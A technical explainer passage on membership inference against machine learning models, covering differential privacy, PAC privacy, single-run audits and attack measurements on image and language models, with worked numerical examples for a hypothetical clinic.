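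Ignorance of the other records doesn't always prevent reconstruction either, since the lottery hands a complete record to anyone who reads its output.

Researchers disagree about whether to assume an adversary who knows every record but one. Humphries and colleagues consider this assumption unrealistically strong for judging attacks in practice. De Fondeville defends it, arguing that any weaker assumption is a guess about what attackers know now and will learn later, and that a data release can't be withdrawn if the guess is wrong. He also gives examples of outsiders who know nearly everyone's status, such as a large health insurer that knows which of its customers have HIV.

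De Fondeville's argument is stronger when a release is permanent, partly because an attacker can sometimes do the subtraction without knowing any individual records. If the clinic publishes the sum on Monday, admits one patient, and publishes it again on Tuesday, the difference is that patient's record. The basic game does not cover this attack, because its adversary receives only one model trained on one fresh dataset. The clinic would need a guarantee that holds for the two releases combined.

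### When the records are not independent

The proofs that differential privacy guarantees resilience in the basic game use the assumption that training records are independent draws from D. Humphries and colleagues replace this assumption with a mixture. Suppose a city has K hospitals, each with its own distribution of patients, D_1 to D_K. The challenger picks a hospital k at random, draws the training set from D_k and trains the model. If b = 0, the challenge record comes from the training set. If b = 1, it comes from a different hospital. The adversary knows all K distributions but not which hospital the challenger picked.

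Without the model, the adversary still has no advantage, because each hospital is equally likely to supply a member or a non-member. Records within one hospital are independent, but to someone who doesn't know the hospital, each training record gives information about all the others.

Salem and colleagues split the advantage in this game by adding and subtracting one term. Write M(source) for the probability that the adversary says "member" when the challenge record comes from that source. The advantage is

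M(training set) − M(other hospital) = [M(training set) − M(same hospital)] + [M(same hospital) − M(other hospital)].

The bracket that compares the training set with fresh patients from the same hospital is the advantage in the basic game, with D_k as the population. The remaining bracket is the property-inference part, which measures how well the adversary can tell which hospital's patients the model suits. The total is therefore at most the largest membership advantage at any one hospital plus the largest property-inference advantage for any pair of hospitals.

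Differential privacy limits only the membership part. Humphries and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case in which all records at a hospital are identical. Suppose every record is 0 at hospital A and 1 at hospital B. The challenger trains on 1,000 records from one of them and publishes their sum with Laplace noise for ε = 0.01, which has a scale of 100. If the records were independent, no adversary could have an advantage above 0.005. But here the published number is near 0 for hospital A and near 1,000 for hospital B, and the noise misleads the adversary only if it moves the number across 500, which happens about 0.3% of the time. The adversary identifies the hospital and checks whether the challenge record matches it, which gives an advantage of 0.99.

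Differential privacy limits the effect of replacing one record to a factor of e^ε, but switching hospitals replaces all n records. Applying the definition n times gives a bound of e^(nε), about 22,000 in this example. Humphries and colleagues stress that this is not a flaw in differential privacy, whose guarantee for single records still holds.

The same arithmetic applies to a patient with many records. If the clinic treats each visit as a record and trains with ε = 0.1, the adversary's advantage against any one visit is at most 0.05. For a patient with 40 visits, ε is effectively 4, and the bound on the advantage in detecting the patient rises to 0.96. A clinic that wants to protect patients has to define neighboring datasets as ones that differ in all the records of one patient.

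### Bounding a particular threat

Differential privacy often reduces accuracy, and it may protect against more than the clinic needs. *Closed-Form Bounds for DP-SGD against Record-level Inference* (Cherubin, Köpf and colleagues, 2024) bounds the membership advantage directly, without calculating ε. The bound applies to DP-SGD, the usual way to train a neural network with differential privacy. Each of DP-SGD's T steps works as follows.

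1. Pick each training record with probability p.
2. Compute each picked record's gradient, and shorten it to length C if it is longer.
3. Add up the gradients, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate, and use the result to adjust the parameters.

Replacing one record changes its average contribution to a step by at most 2pC, since each gradient has a length of at most C and takes part with probability p. Over T steps the combined shift has a length of at most 2pC√T. Cherubin and colleagues replace the record's random participation by its average, which leaves the adversary with two normal distributions to tell apart. The advantage is then at most

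erf(p√T / (√2 · σ)),

plus an approximation error that shrinks as σ grows. To keep every adversary below 51% correct guesses over 5,000 steps, the clinic would need p to be about 0.00035σ. With 100,000 records and σ = 2, that means using about 70 records per step.

For σ of at least 1 and up to 50 passes through the data, the formula's result was within about 0.01 of the result from a much slower numerical method. Cherubin and colleagues advise against using the formula when σ is below 1. It is also loose at low false positive rates. In one setting, at a false positive rate of 1%, it gave an upper bound of 3.8% on the share of members an attack could find, while the best available bound was 1.2%.

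The bound concerns a single threat, but its adversary is much stronger than the one in the basic game because it knows the other training records, the candidates and the model's parameters after every step. The bound therefore assumes nothing about D. Cherubin and colleagues looked for a tighter bound against an adversary who sees only the final model, but did not find one. The clinic faces this weaker adversary if it publishes only the final model.

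The possible reduction in noise is clearer for attribute inference. Cherubin and colleagues show that without some assumption about the gradients, no bound on attribute inference can be tighter than the membership bound, because changing one attribute might change a gradient as much as replacing the whole record. They make no such assumption and instead measure during training how much changing the attribute changes the gradients. On the two datasets they tested, one of incomes and one of purchases, DP-SGD protected attributes considerably better than membership. A clinic that only needs to protect a genetic marker could therefore add less noise.

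Izzo, Yoon and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Membership Inference Privacy*, define a privacy guarantee that limits the success rate of membership attacks. They prove that it requires less randomness than differential privacy, so the model loses less accuracy. They also give a procedure for achieving it that can be applied to any training algorithm with continuous output, such as a list of parameters. An algorithm can therefore have this guarantee without being differentially private at the corresponding ε. In that case, some pair of neighboring datasets is easier to tell apart than ε allows.

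### Guarantees that depend on the population

*PAC Privacy* (Xiao and Devadas, 2022) makes the distribution of the data part of the guarantee. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", a term from learning theory.) The adversary knows the algorithm and the distribution of the whole dataset, sees the output, and tries to infer something about the data. The data owner decides what counts as success, such as recognizing a member or recovering a record to within some error. The guarantee is that no adversary, whatever its computing power, succeeds with more than a stated probability.

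The bound uses the mutual information I between the dataset and the output, measured in natural units (nats). Mutual information measures how much one quantity reveals about another and is 0 when the two are independent. Seeing the output raises the adversary's chance of success by at most √(I/2). With I = 0.005, an adversary that would otherwise be right half the time is right at most 55% of the time, so its membership advantage is at most 0.10.

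The same inequality applies to the basic game, where the best advantage is a total variation distance. This advantage is at most √(I/2), where I is now the mutual information between the model and a single training record. For the sum of 100 coin flips, I is about 0.005, so the bound is about 0.05, close to the true advantage of 0.04.

Xiao and Devadas account for a better-informed adversary by calculating I given what it already knows. If the adversary knows the other 99 flips, the sum reveals the last one, and I rises from 0.005 to 0.69, the full uncertainty of a coin flip. The clinic has to redo the calculation for each kind of knowledge it wants to cover, because a small I for an uninformed adversary doesn't guarantee a small I for an informed one.

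PAC privacy is attractive mainly because the owner can treat the training algorithm as a black box. To prove differential privacy, the owner has to work out how far one record could ever change the output, which can be very hard for a complicated algorithm. For PAC privacy with a deterministic algorithm, the owner draws many datasets from the distribution, runs the algorithm on each, measures how much the output varies, and adds Gaussian noise scaled to that variation. If the output is a single number with variance v, noise with variance v/(2B) keeps the mutual information below B. The guarantee holds with a chosen level of confidence, and higher confidence requires more simulations.

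This noise can be excessive when membership is the only concern. The sum of a million coin flips has a variance of 250,000. Keeping the information about the whole dataset below 0.005 requires noise with a standard deviation of 5,000, compared with about 14 for differential privacy at ε = 0.1, which also gives a smaller upper bound on the advantage. The larger noise also hides the total, which the clinic may have wanted to publish. PAC privacy can need less noise than differential privacy when one record could change the output enormously but rarely does, because PAC privacy measures the typical case, while differential privacy has to allow for the worst.

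Xiao and Devadas allow any joint distribution, so the records may depend on one another, as they do in the mixture game. But the owner must be able to draw from that distribution, and a clinic, for example, has only one sample of its population. If it simulates the draws with last year's patients and this year's are different, the guarantee applies to the wrong population.

The clinic can avoid this problem by creating the randomness itself. It starts with a fixed pool of patients, includes each in the training set with probability one half, and assumes that the adversary knows the whole pool. The distribution is then known exactly, because the clinic's own coin flips produce it. However, about half the data goes unused, and the guarantee covers only who was selected from the pool, not who was in it. In the clinic's case, being in the pool would already reveal a patient's diagnosis.

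Later work mostly adopts this setting. *Residual-PAC Privacy* (2025) includes each record with probability one half when it compares PAC privacy with differential privacy at the same membership inference success rate. In two mean-estimation tasks, its method needed less noise than two earlier PAC methods, especially when the limit on leakage was strict. *Private Prediction via PAC Privacy* (2026) protects a model's predictions instead of the model, and converts the information budget into a limit on how often an adversary can correctly infer whether each person is in a random subset of a known pool.

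Each output gives the adversary a better idea of which records the owner selected, so the noise for the next output has to take this into account. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026), which applies the method to text generation, points out that noise matched to the original distribution protects only against an adversary who has not yet seen any outputs. According to the paper, earlier results on repeated releases required queries fixed in advance or a new random selection at each step, or else let the total leakage grow with the square of the number of steps. *SIMD-PAC-DB* (2026), a system for answering database queries, recalculates its noise from what the adversary could have inferred from previous answers.

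## Estimating the advantage on real models

The game of Yeom and colleagues requires the challenger to draw a new training set and train a new model for every guess. Ten thousand rounds with members and ten thousand with non-members would take 20,000 training runs. Most researchers instead train one model and report an attack's advantage on thousands of records from its training set and thousands of other records.

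This common procedure estimates the attack's advantage against one model. The game's advantage is this advantage averaged over all the models the pipeline might have produced. If the researcher fixes the attack beforehand, the one-model estimate is right on average, but the advantage against any given model may be far from the average.

For example, in the coin-sum pipeline with two flips, an auditor who runs the best adversary against a single model estimates the advantage as near 0 or near 1/2, instead of its true value of 1/4, no matter how many challenge records the auditor tests.

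### Sampling error and the shared model

Suppose an auditor tests 10,000 members and 10,000 non-members. If the verdicts are independent, the standard error of a rate p is √(p(1 − p)/10,000), which is largest at p = 1/2, where it equals 0.005. The advantage is the difference between two such rates, so its standard error is at most

√(0.005² + 0.005²) ≈ 0.007,

and a 95% interval extends about 0.014 either way. Results at low false positive rates are much rougher. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, about ten of the 10,000 non-members determine the threshold, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.05% to 0.17%.

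The standard error of 0.007 accounts for the random choice of challenge records but not of the model. All 20,000 verdicts depend on the same training set and random seed, so if this model leaks more than most, the estimate will be too high. If the advantage varies between models with a standard deviation of 0.03, the standard error of an estimate from one model is √(0.03² + 0.007²), or about 0.031. Testing a million more records would barely change it. Spreading the original 20,000 records over ten models would reduce it to about 0.012.

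Attack performance can vary widely between models. *What Hard Tokens Reveal* (2026) reports attacks on a small language model fine-tuned on clinical notes three times, with the same data and settings but different seeds. One attack had an AUC of 0.884 in the first run and 0.828 and 0.827 in the others. Resampling the test records within any one run gave a standard error of about 0.002, while the standard deviation across the three runs was about 0.033. The AUCs of all five attacks fell by between 0.057 and 0.071 in the later runs, and their ranking stayed the same. One model was therefore enough to compare these attacks but not to measure the risk.

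The variation can also be small. For *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained 127 models on one dataset with different seeds, and the AUC of their attack had a standard deviation of only 0.007. An auditor can't tell which case applies without training more than one model. Both experiments also kept the training set fixed, whereas the game redraws it.

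### Random halves and many shadow models

In the simplest sound design, the auditor starts with a pool of 2N records, trains the model on a random half and uses the other half as non-members. Members and non-members then have the same distribution, apart from the usually small effect of excluding repeats.

To capture the variation between models, the auditor repeats the split. With 128 models, each record is in about 64 of the training sets. The auditor treats each model in turn as the target and gives the attacker the other 127 as shadow models. This gives 128 rounds, each with a redrawn training set and thousands of verdicts, and separate error rates for every record. The rounds are not fully independent, because any two training sets share about half their records and every target also serves as a shadow model for the others. For a clinic with a small model, this procedure is practical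 and close to the game as written.

### Auditing in a single training run

Large models are too expensive to train 128 times. In *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023) instead train one model and flip a coin for each of many records to decide whether to include it in the training set.

1. Choose m records to test, called canaries. They can be real records or artificial ones built to be easy to detect. All other training records stay in.
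2. Flip a fair coin for each canary to decide whether to include it.
3. Train the model once.
4. Give each canary a score, such as its negative loss. Guess "in" for the highest scores and "out" for the lowest, and abstain on the rest.
5. Count the correct guesses.

Others had already audited differential privacy by testing many records on one model, but Steinke and colleagues note that they lacked a justification, because their error rates did not come from independent samples. Steinke and colleagues justify the method by showing that if training is ε-differentially private, the model reveals so little about each coin that the coins remain close to independent even given the model. They prove that the number of correct guesses out of r is then no more likely to reach any given level than the number of heads in r independent tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability e^ε/(e^ε + 1).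 A positive δ adds a small correction.

For example, suppose 800 of 1,000 guesses are correct. The simplest version of their bound subtracts √(½ · 1,000 · ln 20), or about 39, to reach 95% confidence. That leaves 761, and solving e^ε/(e^ε + 1) = 0.761 gives ε ≥ 1.16. If the developer had advertised ε = 1, the audit would have refuted that claim. In an experiment on an image classifier with a proven ε of at most 4, Steinke and colleagues obtained a lower bound of 1.8 from one run, using an auditor who saw every intermediate version of the parameters. The canaries reduced the model's accuracy by less than 5%.

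The theorem tests a claim of differential privacy but does not give a confidence interval for the average-case advantage, especially if the canaries are artificial. Consider a trainer that publishes all its data in half of its runs and nothing in the rest. In a single audit, the guesses would be either perfect, which rightly refutes any claim of pure ε-differential privacy, or no better than chance, which gives a valid but uninformative lower bound of about zero.

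Single-run audits also lose power because the canaries affect one another through the model. According to *UniAud* (2025), these audits become less powerful as the number of audited records grows, and black-box versions are much looser than white-box ones. *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (2025) treats each coin as a bit sent through a noisy channel and derives conditions under which a single run can or cannot support an audit. *Detectability without Interference* (2026) addresses the interference through the design of the canaries.

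### Bias in each design

In *Causal Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks* (Even, Berenfeld and colleagues, 2026), the authors treat a membership test like a drug trial. Including a record is the treatment, and the attack's score on it is the outcome. The effect of inclusion is the record's score with it in the training set minus its score with it left out. Nobody can observe both for the same training run, but an evaluator can estimate the average effect. (If the score is a verdict of 1 for "member" and 0 for "non-member", this average is the membership advantage.)

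| Design | What determines membership | Source of bias | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many runs | A coin flip for one record per model | None | None needed |
| One run | A coin flip for each of many records in one model | Interference between records | None, if training is stable enough |
| No new run | The developer's past choices | Interference, and differences between members and non-members | Reweight the non-members |

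Interference means that including one record changes the model on which the auditor scores all the others. Vaccine trials have a similar problem, since one person's vaccination protects their neighbors. Even and colleagues prove that the ordinary estimate, the members' average score minus the non-members', still works for the loss attack if two quantities are small. One is α, the most that replacing a training record can change the model's average loss on new records. The other is β, the most it can change the loss on any other training record. With n test records, the error is of the order of

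1/√n + α√n + β√n.

For regularized convex problems, such as ridge regression, α is roughly one over the size of the training set. With 1,000 test records in a training set of 100,000, the α term is around 0.0003, compared with 0.03 for ordinary sampling error. There is no such general guarantee for neural networks, though Even et al. argue that β is small for large networks that fit their training data almost perfectly.

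These conditions limit how the model responds to a changed record, but not how much the leak depends on the seed. Suppose a trainer memorizes every training record in half of its runs and none in the other half, with the same loss on all new records in every run. Then α and β are both zero, but an estimate from one run would be far from the average. So when training is random, the result seems to describe the advantage for the seed the auditor used. The three runs on clinical notes suggest that the choice of seed can matter in practice.

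When the evaluator can't train a target model, members and non-members may differ in topic, date or style. To correct for this, Even and colleagues train a classifier, without using the target model, to estimate the probability π that a record with given features is a member. They then weight each non-member by π/(1 − π). In one experiment, members were 90% clean images and 10% noisy ones, and non-members had the reverse mix. With equal numbers of members and non-members, a clean non-member gets a weight of 0.9/0.1 = 9 and a noisy one gets 1/9, so the weighted non-members are 90% clean, like the members. Weighting lowered the attack's AUC from 0.72 to 0.63, close to the 0.65 it reached when both groups actually had the same mix.

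They also fine-tuned a language model on titles of White House statements from the Biden administration. The loss attack's AUC was above 0.95 with titles from the second Trump administration as non-members. Reweighting lowered it to about 0.6, which matched a test using other Biden-era titles. On filtered parts of the Pile, such as code and scientific papers, reweighting removed most of the apparent leak from a 12-billion-parameter Pythia model.

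The method needs overlap, meaning that every kind of member must also occur among the non-members. If a classifier can separate the groups almost perfectly, π is close to 1 for typical members, and the few non-members that resemble them receive nearly all the weight. The correction also removes only the differences that the classifier's features capture. A random split avoids both problems and is preferable when available.

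### Language models with a random split

Hayes and colleagues tested whether earlier attacks on pretrained language models did badly on random splits because the attacks were too weak or because the models leaked too little. They trained over 4,000 models with the GPT-2 architecture on random halves of web text collections. The largest collection held about 100 million records. They attacked each target using LiRA with 128 reference models (also called shadow models). They trained each model in the table for one pass over an amount of text proportional to its size, as is common for large models.

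| Parameters | AUC of LiRA |
|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.592 |
| 85 million | 0.699 |
| 140 million | 0.678 |
| 302 million | 0.689 |
| 489 million | 0.547 |
| 604 million | 0.654 |
| 1,018 million | 0.553 |

If the scores of members and non-members followed normal distributions with equal spread, these AUCs would correspond to advantages between about 0.07 and 0.29. Strong attacks therefore work on these models, but not well. The larger models also trained on more text, so their size does not itself make them safer. When Hayes and colleagues trained every model on the same 8.3 million records, the attack found more members as model size increased.

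Training repeatedly on the same records makes a much bigger difference. Over ten passes through 7 million records, the AUC against a 140-million-parameter model rose from 0.573 to 0.797. With about 500,000 records, it reached 0.944 after three passes and was close to 1 after 13. The table is therefore little reassurance for a clinic that fine-tunes a language model for several passes over a small set of notes.

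Verdicts on single records also varied across the 127 retrained models mentioned earlier, each with 302 million parameters. Hayes and colleagues attacked all of them with the same reference models and set each threshold for a false positive rate of 2%. For 18.4% of members, the split between "member" and "non-member" verdicts was statistically indistinguishable from fair coin flips. For 39.8%, two randomly chosen runs disagreed at least 40% of the time. Among non-members, these shares were only 0.03% and 0.2%. Verdicts may vary partly because the seed sets the order of training, and records used late in training are easier to detect.

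For "member" verdicts, Hayes and colleagues seem to go too far in concluding that even a correct verdict on a coin-flip record is not reliable knowledge of membership. Because the split is random, coin-flip records should also make up about 18.4% of non-members, yet the attack flags only 2% of all non-members. Even if every false alarm were a coin-flip record, the attack would flag about 11% of coin-flip non-members, compared with about half of coin-flip members. A "member" verdict would therefore still multiply the odds of membership by more than four on average. The instability does undermine "non-member" verdicts, which only about halve the odds for these records and so can't clear a developer who denies having used a particular text.

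In a more recent experiment, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026, *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*) used a real developer's training recipe. They repeated the last 50 billion tokens of pretraining for OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. They matched 7,814 pairs of documents by source, length and difficulty, and inserted one document from each pair, chosen by coin flip. The institute's own run used the same seed and otherwise the same data, so it shows what the model would have been like without the insertions. The next table covers the 4,832 pairs in which the inserted document was new to the model and appeared once.

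| What the attack compares the model with | AUC |
|---|---|
| Nothing, using the average log-probability | 0.519 |
| Nothing, using the best such score tested | 0.566 |
| The published model from before this training stage | 0.603 |
| A model trained on the official data with another seed | 0.745 |
| The official run with the same seed | 0.767 |

No real attacker has the last comparison model, but the one with another seed works almost as well. Even so, with a single threshold for all documents, the attack using the best comparison model identified only 3.8% of members at a false positive rate of 1%. Averaging scores over many documents gives much stronger evidence. When Banaei and colleagues compared the average score of 20 inserted documents with that of 20 held-out ones, the AUC was 0.990.

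Their experiment also measures interference directly. Scientific papers that they never inserted became more likely under the new model, by 0.042 in log-probability per token, because it had trained on other papers of the same kind. Inserting a paper added only 0.023 more. An auditor who compared inserted papers with unrelated non-members would therefore have measured mostly the effect of the subject matter. Comparing documents within pairs removes this shift on average, but the shift varies between documents, which is a main reason why single documents are hard to detect. The 95% interval for the AUC of 0.767 runs from 0.759 to 0.774, but it comes from resampling the pairs of one altered run, so it doesn't cover variation between runs.

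### Why the measured advantage is a lower bound

Each of these experiments tests particular attacks. The best adversary does at least as well as any of them, so an attack's true advantage is only a lower bound on what the pipeline leaks. The measured advantage can exceed the true one by chance, or because the auditor chose the best threshold after seeing the results, so it is safer to report the lower end of a valid confidence interval.

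The bounds have changed a lot without any change in the models, as the earlier comparison of LiRA with a simple loss threshold showed. Small choices within one attack also matter. When Hayes and colleagues ran LiRA against a 140-million-parameter language model, they got an AUC of 0.576 using the model's raw output scores and 0.678 using its loss. More reference models helped up to a point, but doubling the number trained with each record from 128 to 256 improved the AUC by only 0.2%. LiRA therefore has little more to gain from extra models, though a different attack might still do better.

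Banaei and colleagues raised their bound by changing only how they processed the scores. Dividing each document's score by an estimate of its noise increased the share of members found at a 1% false positive rate from 3.8% to 8.8%. Setting a separate threshold for each group of documents, which requires non-members from the same group, increased it to 31.4%, so the 3.8% figure had understated the leak about eightfold.

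### Estimating vulnerability without reference models

A developer who wants to compare dozens of training settings can't run LiRA on each, but can use the estimate from *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models*, which takes less compute and relies on the simple loss attack's true negative rate. Here, that rate is the share of test records whose loss is higher than that of nearly all training records. LiRA does best on records that have a low loss because the model was trained on them, but would have had a high loss otherwise. These records are missing from the high-loss tail of the training set, while similar records remain in the tail of the test set. The true negative rate therefore indicates how many members LiRA can find.

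For image classifiers, this share predicted LiRA's true positive rate at a 0.1% false positive rate with a root-mean-square error of 0.036 across ten architectures and four datasets. It did better than RMIA, an attack designed to need few reference models. Language models' losses are nearly symmetric and have no such tail, so the method instead uses the AUC of the simple loss attack. The error was 0.018 across five GPT-2 models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters.

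An error of 3.6 percentage points is tolerable when LiRA finds 20% of members, but not when it finds 0.2%. The method can therefore pick out badly leaking models but can't show that a model leaks almost nothing. It also predicts only LiRA's success, so it would miss any leakage that LiRA misses. A clinic could use it to discard the worst training settings, then train shadow models for the few that remain.
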